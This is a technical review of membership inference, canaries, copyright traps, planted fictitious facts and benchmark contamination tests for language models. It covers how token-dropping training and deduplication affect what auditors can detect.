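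The random insertions in *Hubble* allow a fair comparison of membership inference scores. Wei and colleagues removed from the web corpus 7,540 documents that matched texts they planned to insert, and they used the texts randomly assigned zero copies as non-members. Because chance decided which texts became members, a test can't score well by detecting differences in date or source.

The table gives the AUC on passages from little-read Gutenberg books for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The last column is for Min-K%++, a score that compares each token's log-probability with the average and spread across all the tokens the model could have chosen there, then averages only the lowest results. The theory is that the model should not assign very low probabilities even to the words of a training text that are hardest to predict.

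| Copies in training | Loss | Zlib | Min-K%++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.530 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.551 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.949 |

With one copy, all three scores were close to chance. Min-K%++ was clearly the best at four and 16 copies but, unexpectedly, got worse at 256. The zlib correction didn't help, probably because the passages are all book prose of similar difficulty. Test questions were easier to detect than book passages. With four copies, Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.731 on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models.

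An author whose novel appeared once in the training data therefore gets very little evidence from any single passage, even if the developer did nothing to suppress recall. Combining passages can strengthen the evidence. If the errors on different passages were independent, 400 passages with an AUC of 0.539 each would give an AUC of about 0.97 for the whole book. But the errors are correlated, because a writer's predictable style affects every passage. The gain in practice depends on whether the auditor can find equally predictable unseen books for comparison.

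### The test on goldfish models

Hans and colleagues ran their membership test on the 1.1-billion-parameter models that had trained on 2,000 Wikipedia passages. They compared these passages with 2,000 held-out Wikipedia passages and measured how many of the training passages they could identify using the loss and zlib scores at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

With ordinary training, the loss score identified over 95% of the members. With the goldfish loss at k = 3 or k = 4, it identified fewer than 10%, but the zlib score still identified well over 60% at every goldfish setting tested. "Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" concludes that nobody should rely on the goldfish loss to prevent membership inference, which is clearly right. But it also calls the difference from ordinary training marginal, when the difference is very large for an auditor who uses the loss score at a strict cut-off.

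Each of these members had appeared 50 times in 20 billion tokens, which is about 20 times as dense as the 64 copies in 500 billion tokens that already gave an AUC of 0.996 in *Hubble*. The results are therefore good evidence that a heavily repeated text remains detectable after goldfish training, but they are not evidence that an auditor could detect a novel the developer had used once.

The two scores differ widely even though both use the same average loss. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each of the four texts has about 1,000 tokens, and the mask drops one token in four. "Kept" tokens are those that count in the goldfish loss.

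| Text | Loss on kept tokens | Loss on dropped tokens | Average loss | Compressed size | Zlib score × 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member, ordinary training | 0.1 | (none dropped) | 0.10 | 2,000 bytes | 0.05 |
| Member, goldfish training | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.83 | 2,000 bytes | 0.41 |
| Predictable non-member | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 700 bytes | 1.14 |
| Typical non-member | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 2,000 bytes | 1.50 |

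The goldfish model has learned the kept tokens almost perfectly, but its loss on the dropped tokens is the same as if it had never seen the text. The dropped tokens raise its average loss to 0.83, slightly above the 0.80 of an article that is easy to predict, such as a templated stub about a village. If one non-member in 500 is that easy to predict, an auditor who can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 0.1% has to set the cut-off below 0.80 and misses the goldfish member. The ordinary member's loss of 0.10 is still well below the cut-off.

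The zlib score avoids this problem because the template article compresses to about a third of the size, which raises its score to 1.14. The goldfish member's score of 0.41 is again clearly lower.

Typical members and non-members are far apart on either score in this example, so the AUC could stay high even if the loss score's true positive rate at a strict cut-off falls sharply. That may be what Hans and colleagues meant when they called the difference marginal. The strict rate is also noisy in a test of this size. If they scored 2,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1% allows two false positives, so a handful of unusually easy articles decides the result.

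Near-copies could also have contributed. The models trained mostly on web text, which includes many copies of Wikipedia. Some held-out passages may have had low loss because near-copies of them were in the training data. But compression wouldn't correct for that, so the zlib score's good results suggest that differences in difficulty were the main cause.

The effect depends heavily on the drop rate. The average loss of a goldfish member is

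(1 − 1/k) × (loss on kept tokens) + (1/k) × (loss on dropped tokens)

At k = 50, the member in the example would have an average loss of 0.16, far below that of the predictable article. The loss score should therefore work nearly as well as it does after ordinary training, provided the model has learned the kept tokens equally well. Consistent with this, Hans and colleagues found that the goldfish loss weakened the tests most at small k. Apertus, which uses k = 50, may not have learned the kept tokens that well, because it couldn't recite even the stretches between the gaps. If a membership test on Apertus fails, the size of the corpus may be a bigger reason than the mask.

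The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on a text that appears only once. If the dropped tokens contribute nothing, the reduction in average loss from training shrinks by a fraction 1/k. Suppose a reference-model test has an AUC of 0.69 after ordinary training, and the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width. The AUC would then be about 0.65 at k = 4 and practically unchanged at k = 50. For rare texts, the goldfish loss makes an auditor's test only slightly weaker, because there was little to detect even after ordinary training.

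Some scores should do worse than plain loss. Min-K%, a simpler relative of Min-K%++, averages the log-probabilities of the least probable tokens in a text, for example the lowest 20%. In a well-learned text with a quarter of its tokens dropped, nearly all of those would be dropped tokens, so the score would mostly measure how well the model predicts tokens it never learned to predict. This is a prediction based on how the score works, as Hans and colleagues report results only for loss and zlib.

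### What an auditor who knows the mask could do

The goldfish mask also leaves a pattern that an auditor could look for. The hash decides which tokens to drop from the preceding tokens alone, so anyone who knows the tokenizer, the hash function, k and h can work out the mask for any text. The auditor could then calculate

gap = (average loss on dropped tokens) − (average loss on kept tokens)

The hash drops tokens regardless of how hard they are to predict. In a text the model has never seen, the dropped and kept tokens should therefore have about the same average loss. In a member, the kept tokens should have a lower loss, because the model trained on them. In the invented example, the gap between the two averages is 2.9 for the goldfish member and zero for both non-members, including the very predictable one. Because the dropped tokens come from the same text, they serve as a control group,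 and the auditor needs neither a compression program nor reference models to correct for difficulty.

This is an inference from how the goldfish loss works, and Hans and colleagues did not test it. Still, the arithmetic suggests it could work for repeated texts. If token losses have a standard deviation of 3, a non-member of 1,000 tokens will typically have a gap of about 0.2 in either direction by chance at k = 4, and about 0.7 at k = 50, because the mask then drops only 20 tokens. A real gap of 2.9 would be clearly larger than either.

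For a text that the model saw once, heavier masking would help the auditor. Suppose training on a 100,000-token novel lowered the loss on its kept tokens by 0.05 on average. At k = 4, the loss on masked and kept tokens in a text of that length would typically differ by about 0.02 by chance, so the auditor would have moderate evidence. At k = 50, the chance difference would be about 0.07, and the real gap would be too small to distinguish from it. The auditor could reduce this noise by first subtracting another model's loss on each token, but that model must not have trained on the novel.

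The auditor could also control false positives without any non-member texts, for example by generating 999 fake masks with the same drop rate but different hash functions and computing the gap under each. For a text the model never saw, the real mask should be no different from the fakes and would have the largest gap in only about 1 in 1,000 cases. If the real mask does have the largest gap, that is strong evidence that the model trained on the text, or on another text with the same passages.

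Identical passages get identical masks wherever they appear, so a novel that quotes a famous speech would have a positive gap on those lines even if the novel was never in the data. When copies of a text differ in formatting, the model may learn from one copy the tokens that the mask dropped in another, which shrinks the gap. The average loss also falls, however, and the ordinary scores work better, so an auditor would do well to use both the gap and those scores.

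This test requires token probabilities and the developer's cooperation, or at least a published masking algorithm. The Apertus team published its algorithm, so outsiders could try the test on its models. A developer who wanted to prevent the test could keep the hash function secret without hurting the model's performance.

An auditor could work around a secret mask by training reference models the way the developer trains its models. Rossi and colleagues extended LiRA, which usually uses only the average loss across tokens, to use each token's loss and the correlations between tokens. In their strongest example, this uncovered up to 87.5 times as much memorization at a false positive rate of 0.01%. They tested it on a small model trained from scratch and on fine-tuned language models, all with the ordinary loss. If the auditor trained reference models with the developer's goldfish software,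 the models' losses on dropped tokens would be about the same whether or not they had seen the text. The test would then give those tokens little weight, even if the auditor did not know which ones they were.

### Deduplication and near-copies

Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, conclude that deduplication alone does little to protect against their membership inference test, although removing copies of a text should weaken its trace and make it much harder to detect. The test uses a model's attention patterns, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. A small classifier learns from labelled examples how these patterns differ between members and non-members. They applied the test to two versions of Pythia, a family of open models, one trained on the Pile, a large public corpus, and the other on a deduplicated Pile. The AUC differed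 by at most about 0.03 between the versions. It was 0.99 in both for GitHub code, and about 0.70 for comments from Hacker News, a technology forum.

This conclusion is sound for the sampled texts, but it doesn't apply to every text. Deduplication changes the number of copies only for texts that had duplicates. The comparison doesn't single those out, so it can't show whether a text that once appeared 64 times is still easy to detect after deduplication. The GitHub result is also suspiciously high. Even plain perplexity had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 on GitHub code in the ordinary Pythia models, far above what *Hubble* found for single copies. The members and non-members in this sample may be different kinds of code. A classifier could then separate them without detecting memorization, and deduplication wouldn't affect it. The Hacker News result is less open to this objection, since perplexity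 had an AUC of only about 0.6 there. An auditor also needs the model's weights and some texts whose membership is known to use the test.

Deduplication can also lead a test to flag the wrong text. Deduplication software keeps one of several near-copies of an article and deletes the rest. If the writer of a deleted version runs a membership test on it, the model's loss will be low because the model trained on the version that was kept. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often near-copies cause this mistake.

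They took 200 stories that had near-copies elsewhere in CC-News, a collection of online news articles, usually because several sites had run the same agency report. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on different selections of the data, so that sometimes a story was absent but a near-copy was present. Their LiRA test used reference models trained on neither the story nor its near-copy, with a cut-off set for a false positive rate of 1%. It wrongly flagged 99.70% of the absent stories as training data. For stories without near-copies, the false positive rate was close to the intended 1%.

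They then used deduplication software to remove near-copies with a similarity of 80% or more, and retrained the models. With the cut-off now set to allow a false positive rate of 5%, the test still gave false positives in about 92% of cases where the remaining near-copy was 50% to 70% similar, and about 99% where it was 70% to 80% similar. The rate was 10% when the only related texts were paraphrases with almost none of the same wording, so the false positives came mostly from shared wording rather than from training on text about the same events.

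The models did retain some trace of the exact story. When all the models had seen near-copies, a test could still distinguish those that had also seen the exact story from those that hadn't, with an AUC of 0.75. But the auditor has to find the near-copies, because the test must be calibrated with reference models that have seen them too. For stories with eight near-copies, the false positive rate was still 70% when Liu and colleagues included one near-copy in the reference data, and 6% when they included four. An outsider can rarely know how many versions of an article a developer's crawler collected.

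These models were fine-tuned, and each article has much more influence in fine-tuning than in pretraining. LiRA was almost perfect when there were no near-copies, whereas Hayes and colleagues got much weaker results on pretrained models. Both the correct signal and the false one should be weaker in pretraining, but there is no obvious reason for the false one to weaken more.

A test for exposure to any version of a story had an AUC of 0.98, so a positive result is good evidence that the model trained on the story in some form. That may be enough for a novelist, since a pirated copy with different punctuation is still the same novel. A newspaper that wants to show in court that a developer took an agency report from the newspaper's website needs evidence of the exact source. In that case, Liu and colleagues recommend reporting only that the model was trained on some version of the text, and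 looking for proof of the source in training files or access logs.

### Memorized but not extractable

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily LiRA identified a text as a member and how easily an attacker could extract it. But they tested a small model that had seen each text once. Such a model recites almost nothing, so there was little variation in extraction for the membership scores to correlate with.

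Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove a more general result. They count a text as memorized if adding it to the training data improves, on average, the model's score on the text. The scores they consider use only the model's predictions along the text itself, which includes loss and perplexity. They count a text as extractable if someone who doesn't know it can recover it by querying the model. They prove that neither property implies the other:

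- A training method can produce models that have measurably memorized a text but from which no attack is likely to recover it. The chance of success shrinks exponentially with the length of the text, even for an attacker who has the weights.
- A training method can produce models from which anyone with the right prompt can recover the text with certainty, although every score of this kind is exactly the same as if the model had never trained on it.

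The theorem shows what is possible, and its proof uses artificial training methods. In practice, it means an audit of one property can't replace an audit of the other. A rights holder who finds that a model has a low loss on a text has evidence that the developer used it, but can't infer that the model would reproduce it.

Token dropping resembles the first case, since the loss on a text still falls while the model becomes very unlikely to recite a long passage of it. The resemblance is only partial, because the models in the theorem resist every possible attack. With a goldfish model, an attacker may still be able to guess the easier dropped words or extract the short stretches between them. Che and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces models like those in the first half of their theorem.

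An attacker could try to get past the dropped tokens by generating many continuations and using a membership score to pick out the real one. Evidence from ordinary training suggests that the score would add little. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, the openings of 1,000 passages from its training data and generated 20 continuations of each. With the best generation methods, choosing the most probable continuation gave the exact text for about half of the passages. Some membership scores did slightly better, most did about the same, and a few did worse.

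The second half of the theorem is more worrying for auditors, because loss-based tests would miss a text that was fully recoverable. Che and colleagues demonstrated this on models with more than a billion parameters, where one prompt recovered a planted text word for word although standard membership tests had not detected it. Hiding a text this way takes deliberate effort by someone who controls the training, and it fails if the model trains directly on the text in the usual way, because the loss on the text then falls. A goldfish model trains directly on most of the text, so the goldfish loss alone would not hide a text from a membership test in this way.

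## Canaries under token dropping and deduplication

A data owner can remove most of the guesswork from a membership test by planting a canary that contains something chosen at random, such as a code. The codes that the owner didn't choose serve as a comparison group. A model that never trained on the canary would assign the planted code a higher probability than the others only by chance, so a much higher probability is good evidence that the developer used the data. But the canary first has to pass the developer's filters and have a detectable effect on the model, and suppression can interfere with both.

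### Reciting and ranking

The owner can ask the model to recite the canary or, with access to token probabilities, rank the canary's loss among those of the random alternatives. The standard measure of this rank is exposure:

exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank of the canary)

Suppose a company plants a sentence that ends in a four-digit code, drawn at random from the 10,000 possible codes. After training, an auditor computes the loss on the sentence with each possible code. If the planted code has the fifth-lowest loss, its exposure is log2(10,000) − log2(5) = 13.29 − 2.32 = 10.97. A code that was not in the training data would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of ranking in the top five. The probability of reaching a given exposure by chance is 2^(−exposure). The median exposure for a code absent from the training data is about 1, and the maximum for 10,000 candidates is 13.29.

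A planted code can rank first, and so have the maximum exposure, even if the model rarely writes it. For example, if the code has a probability of 1 in 500 and every other code has less, the model will write it only once in 500 attempts on average. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, saw a similar difference when they fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite rough emails, with codes in some of the rewritten versions. With eight copies of each of these emails, the median exposure was 4, so a typical code ranked about 625th out of 10,000. With 16 copies, the typical code ranked first and the model often recited it.

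Recital tests and loss tests work best with different canaries. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on emails from the energy company Enron, with canaries mixed in, and held back 3,000 similar canaries as a control. In the recital test, the model received the first 50 tokens of a canary and had to produce the next ten. The researchers subtracted the number of held-back canaries it completed, because some endings are guessable. In the loss test, they measured how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of each canary. The best canaries for the recital test were less random than the best ones for the loss test. A data owner who expects to see only a model's text output should therefore plant canaries closer to ordinary prose.

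### Benchmark canary strings

The best-known canaries are benchmark canary strings, unique identifiers that researchers put in a benchmark's files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, introduced the practice in 2022 with a random string of 32 hexadecimal digits. Many later benchmarks included the same string so that a filter for BIG-bench would catch them too. The string also appears in blog posts about evaluations.

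A model that can recite the string without searching the web must have trained on something that contained it, because 32 random hexadecimal digits are too many to guess. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Gemini 3 Pro reliably produces the BIG-bench string and concluded that Google had probably trained it on a broad set of benchmark data. A follow-up post, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, reported the same of Claude Opus 4.5 and listed GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as earlier cases. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of the leading models released in 2026.

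The recital doesn't show that the models trained on benchmark questions, because they could have learned the canary string from a blog post that discusses it but contains no questions. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review of Gemini 3 Pro, makes this point and treats the recital as evidence that Google doesn't filter out the string aggressively enough.

According to the follow-up post, Google chooses not to filter on canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini said that Google instead removes text that contains benchmark questions, whether or not it includes the string. Gemini would therefore probably learn the string even if Google's filter removed every BIG-bench question.

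The commenter disagrees with the post about which filter is better. The post argues that Google's filter misses benchmarks that Google didn't think of, transcripts of models working through test problems, and online discussions of individual questions. The commenter replied that the filter should catch the transcripts and discussions because it looks for the questions themselves. The commenter considers it stronger than filtering on the string, but would use both. Using both seems right, because a filter for known questions misses benchmarks that aren't on its list and a filter for the string misses questions copied without it.

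Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain. In the system card published with the model, Anthropic writes that it dropped documents containing the BIG-bench string, and sometimes whole collections of associated documents. It also reports that some evaluation documents passed its filters because their formatting differed. The string may have entered the training data the same way, for instance with a line break in the middle, but that is a guess.

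Anthropic also found that rephrased questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, had remained in the training data along with solutions and model-written answers. Rephrased questions will often lack any canary string that came with the originals. A model can therefore train on test questions without learning the string, and the reverse is also possible. Anthropic suggests that people who publish a model's answers to test questions attach canary strings to the answers too.

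*AgentFairBench (2026)*, a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, attaches the same canary string to its public files and to every item in a private question set. If a model reproduces the string, the developer may have crawled the public files. The benchmark treats this as a sign that the private set has leaked if the developer never had access to the public files. An outsider will struggle to show that no copy of a public string reached the developer, so a separate secret string for the private questions would have provided better evidence.

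The benchmark also checks for near-matches, in case a model changes or omits a character. But 22 of the string's 28 characters are just the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and hyphens. A model that had learned only this format and made up the last six characters would match about 79% of the string, so the near-match threshold has to be well above that.

### What token dropping does to a short string

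No one seems to have tested canary strings on a model trained with the goldfish loss, so we can only infer the effects from the method. A string like BIG-bench's is roughly 25 tokens long, depending on the tokenizer. If the loss skips one token in k, the chance that it includes all 25 is (1 − 1/k)^25, which is about 0.075% at k = 4 and about 60% at k = 50. Skipping a token makes a random string harder to memorize than prose, because the model can't infer the token from grammar or general knowledge.

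An auditor can recover some of these cases by tolerating small errors. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual exact-match test misses a lot of what models have memorized. If the auditor allows one wrong token in the 25-token string, and the model continues correctly afterward, the 60% rises to 91%. At k = 4, the figure rises only from 0.075% to 0.7%, because the loss leaves out about six of the 25 tokens on average.

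Ranking a canary against random alternatives is much less sensitive to dropped tokens than testing whether the model recites it in full. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of a canary's 19 kept tokens, and 0.01 to each of its six dropped tokens and to every token of a random alternative. The chance of a full recital is 0.9^19 × 0.01^6, or about 1 in 7 trillion. But the canary is still 90^19 (about 10^37) times as probable as a typical alternative, so it easily ranks first.

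Token dropping affects very short secrets more. If the loss always drops the last digit of a four-digit code, the model can learn the first three digits but gets no training signal to distinguish the ten codes that begin with them. The planted code then ranks in the top ten, with an exposure between 9.97 and 13.29, and the model gets the last digit right about one time in ten. Even an exposure of 9.97 would be strong evidence that the developer used the data.

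The analysis so far assumes that the loss drops the same tokens in every copy of the string. The goldfish loss does that only if the text before the string is also the same, because it decides whether to drop a token by hashing the h tokens before it. With h = 13, the hash for each of the first 13 tokens in the 25-token string includes some of the text before the string. If that text differs between documents, only the last 12 tokens are treated the same way in every copy. With h = 50, the hash for all 25 tokens includes text before the string, so documents that differ there get different masks.

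The model can then learn tokens from one document that the mask drops in another. At k = 50, two documents are enough for a 99% chance that the model trains on every token of the string at least once. At k = 4, it takes about six documents.

Whether every copy of a canary string gets the same mask depends on what people paste with it. Benchmark files often put a standard warning before the string, telling developers not to train on the data. If the warning is about 20 tokens long, a 13-token window falls entirely within the warning and the string, so every copy gets the same mask. A 50-token window also reaches the text before the warning, which can differ between documents and change the mask. Apertus uses a 50-token window, so it is poorly protected against learning a canary string that appears in hundreds of different documents.

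Apertus could recite some famous works, which fits the argument. But Hans and colleagues found only slightly more recall with a random mask than with a fixed one, so a string masked differently in each document may be harder to learn than the arithmetic implies.

### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to include streets that didn't exist so that they could prove when a rival had copied their maps. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov et al., 2024) tried the same idea on CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The model was difficult to audit. On books without traps, two published tests for whether a document was in the training data had AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524, barely better than guessing.

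The researchers used Llama 2 7B to write trap passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens. They inserted one trap at random places in each book, up to 1,000 times, and CroissantLLM trained on each book twice. They divided CroissantLLM's loss on a passage by Llama's, and compared this ratio between planted traps and similar passages they had not planted. The table gives the AUC.

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
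| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest, most repeated traps were reasonably detectable. Traps that were hard for Llama to predict worked better than predictable ones, with AUCs of roughly 0.8 versus 0.65 among the longest, most repeated traps. An owner could also combine several different traps. Ten traps with an AUC of 0.748 each would give a combined AUC of about 0.98 if their evidence were independent.

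The number of copies is a serious practical problem. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, and the average book in the experiment had 98,000. No novelist would publish the result, because about half of it would be gibberish. A newspaper, however, could hide traps in its web pages. Meeus and colleagues put one in an invisible part of a page and confirmed that a standard web crawler picked it up.

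The token-dropping loss should have little effect on this test, which measures the model's loss and doesn't require the model to recite anything. If the signal shrinks by a fraction 1/k and the scores are normally distributed, the AUC falls from 0.748 to about 0.69 at k = 4 and 0.74 at k = 50.

Deduplication is a much bigger threat. Software that only compares whole documents would leave the traps in place, but software that deletes repeated passages of 50 tokens or more would reduce 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap to one, and the AUC for one copy was 0.550. A trap just below the 50-token limit would survive, but even 1,000 copies of a 50-token trap only reached an AUC of 0.627. Meeus and colleagues argued that most developers deduplicate whole documents, because removing repeated passages is expensive and can hurt performance. But at least two large public datasets, RefinedWeb and MADLAD-400,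 had already had repeated passages removed.

### Copies the model can look up

A thousand copies may have left such a weak trace partly because the model could predict most of them without memorizing them. CroissantLLM trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. In an average book with 1,000 copies of a long trap, each sequence would contain about ten. After the first one, the model can predict the others by copying from earlier in the sequence.

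The OpenAI experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues are good evidence that copying can replace memorization. The researchers fine-tuned models with the user's message masked, so the model read the message but the loss counted only the reply. The code was always in the reply, so the model always trained on it. In some runs the code was also in the user's message, and in others the researchers blanked it out there. After training, they measured exposure with the code hidden.

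The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort customers' banking questions by topic. When the canary code was visible in the message, its median exposure was below 1.2 after 64 copies, about the same as for a code the model had never seen. When the code was blanked out, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 copies. The models trained with visible codes had learned to copy the code from the message, and when the researchers put a different code there, GPT-OSS-20B wrote that one every time.

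Results for disguised codes fell between these two extremes. In the email experiments, for example, the model memorized codes written in binary more than visible codes but less than hidden ones. The harder a code was to work out from the message, the more the model memorized it.

These experiments don't test token dropping, since the loss always included the code. They also cover only fine-tuning, so applying their results to copyright traps is speculative. But if pretraining works the same way, a publisher would do better to put one copy of a trap on each of 1,000 pages than ten copies on each of 100. Likewise, a benchmark's canary string would work better spread across separate files than repeated at the top of every question in one file.

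### Traps with a few changed words

A trap can work even if its copies aren't identical. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned CroissantLLM on 100 books, each containing ten copies of its own 100-token trap. The AUC was 0.90 with exact copies and 0.87 when they replaced four tokens in every copy except the original. With 32 tokens replaced, it fell to 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy, so the model evidently learned from copies that only partly matched.

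These AUCs are much higher than those for ten copies in the earlier experiment because they come from fine-tuning. The small difference between exact and altered copies is more likely to carry over to pretraining than the AUCs themselves.

Whether a trap survives deduplication depends on where its copies are changed. With four changes placed randomly, the longest stretch shared by any two copies averaged 61 tokens, enough for software with a 50-token minimum to find it. Spacing the changes evenly cut the average to 41 tokens, below that minimum, and the AUC was nearly the same at 0.86. A developer who knew about the method could still look for near-matches of short passages, but that takes far more computation on a web-sized corpus.

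Changed tokens also alter the goldfish mask at the h positions that follow them. Four evenly spread changes affect the mask over about half of a 100-token trap when h = 13, and over nearly all of it when h = 50. If the mask drops a token in one copy, the model can probably learn it from another. In exact copies with h = 13, the mask after the first 13 tokens is the same every time, so at k = 4 the model never trains on about 22 of the trap's 100 tokens.

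The changes that protect a trap from deduplication should therefore also protect it from token dropping. Both this prediction and the figures for canary strings follow from how the mask works, and neither has been measured.

### Fictitious facts

In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended this idea by planting a made-up fact without repeating any particular wording. They invented the Heritage Pie, a dessert from Argentina that contains pheasant, okra and papaya, and had a language model write many different documents about it. They then ranked the trained model's loss on the planted version of the fact against its losses on 1,000 alternatives with randomly chosen countries and ingredients.

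In a model with 160 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, 256 documents were enough for a statistically significant result at every document length tested. Identical documents worked somewhat better than varied ones, but the difference mostly disappeared with more documents. The trace weakened when the corpus grew to a billion tokens.

They also ran three kinds of watermark (the paper's term for such planted text) through deduplication filters: ten copies of a random ten-character string, 25 copies of a 100-token English passage, and 25 different documents about the pie.

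| Filter | Random strings | Repeated passage | Fictitious fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes exact repeats of 50 tokens or more | Survives | About half removed | Survives |
| Deletes documents that are at least 80% similar | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Looks for phrases with unusual frequency and loss | Detected | Detected | Survives |

The pie documents survived the exact filter because the longest phrase they shared was five words long. The last filter in the table simulates a developer trying to remove watermarks by looking for phrases that are repeated unusually often for how predictable they are. The pie documents looked much like the rest of the data, so removing them this way would have discarded a lot of ordinary text. But a developer who learned about the pie could find them by searching for its name.

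Token dropping should also have little effect on a fictitious fact. The words before "Argentina" differ from document to document, so the goldfish mask drops the word in some and keeps it in others. At k = 4, a model given 256 documents would still train on the word in about 192 of them. No one seems to have tested this either.

An auditor can also check for a fictitious fact using only the model's text output. Cui and colleagues took OLMo 7B, an open model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and continued its training on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie. After further training on question answering, the model named the right country and ingredients 76.5% of the time on average. However, the documents made up about 0.5% of the added text and came near the end of training. If a publisher planted the same 1,000 documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens, the trace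 would be much weaker.

### When a canary stays silent

If a test finds no trace of a canary, the developer may not have used the data, the filters may have removed the canary, or the test may be too weak. An audit needs a positive control, a model known to have memorized the canaries, to show that the test can detect them.

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) tested canaries in hospitals' electronic health records (EHRs). They added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained a small model on the records of 228,508 patients. They then tested whether the model could predict a patient's label from the rest of the record. The AUC was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for other patients.

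A result so close to chance could mean that the model had memorized very little, or that the test was bad at detecting memorization. To help distinguish these, the researchers deliberately overfitted another model by training it on only 1,000 patients. The same test had an AUC of 1.000 on those patients and 0.500 on others. This shows that the test can detect strong memorization, which makes it much more plausible that the main model memorized the labels only weakly. The test might still miss moderate memorization, and a series of control models with increasing repetition would be a better way to check for that.

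The weak signal was detectable only because there were so many canaries. With over 200,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.547 to 0.551. If an owner had planted only 100 labels, chance would typically have moved the AUC by about 0.06 in either direction, so 0.549 would have been indistinguishable from 0.5.

The control also has to use the same suppression method as the model under audit. The label in the hospital study is a single token, so the goldfish loss with k = 4 would drop it for about a quarter of patients on every pass through the data. Even a badly overfitted model would have to guess those labels, and would get about 87.5% of all labels right. An auditor who compared it with a control trained on the ordinary loss would wrongly conclude that the goldfish model had memorized all the labels less well, when it had never trained on some of them.

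Putting the controls in the same training run as the canaries is also risky. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that adding heavily repeated canaries made a model memorize the rarer ones better. For GPT-OSS-20B, canaries with four copies had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the canaries had four copies, and 13.29, the maximum, when some of the others had more. An auditor who added strong controls to a run could therefore make the real canaries look much easier to detect than they would be without the controls.

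Timing matters just as much. With eight copies and a constant learning rate (the size of the training updates), the median exposure was 3.68 for canaries in the first fifth of training and 13.29 for those in the last fifth. When the learning rate fell over the course of training, as is common, the median was 8.76 for the first fifth and 1.32 for the last, so canaries near the end left almost no trace even though the model had trained on each one eight times. A data owner outside the company can't choose when the developer's software reaches a planted page, and usually can't find out.

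## Contamination detection when test answers are learned but not recited

People who run benchmarks mostly want to know whether a model's score is too high because it trained on the questions. The test supplies each question, so a model that has learned the answers can score well even if it cannot recite the questions. Suppression could therefore stop a model from reciting a benchmark without lowering its inflated score much. How serious this is depends on which traces an auditor looks for.

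### How auditors detect contamination

The most direct method is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. Wei and colleagues did this to clean the corpus for their *Hubble* models. For a passage of more than 40 tokens, they searched for runs half as long as the passage, starting a quarter of its length apart. In an 80-token passage, those are the 40-token runs that start at tokens 1, 21 and 41. Test questions are often so short that deleting every matching document would have removed too much data, so they left the matching questions out of the experiment instead. Token dropping doesn't affect this search because the search doesn't involve the model. But the search misses paraphrases, and outsiders can rarely run it.

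An auditor without the data can give the model the first half of a test question and ask for the rest. The first half reveals a lot, so a good guess can be mistaken for memorization. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a stricter test. The researchers gave base models (models without chat training) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if it was not in the prompt and the model wrote it out in full, with its options and correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval, including the reference solutions and a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

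The ERNIE result is hard to explain without contamination, but exact matching can miss a lot of contamination. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval with more tests, yet ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of it, probably because the reference solutions are written differently. Exact matching can also give false positives. On WinoGrande, where the questions come in nearly identical pairs, all four models in the study had apparent leak rates between 12% and 15%.

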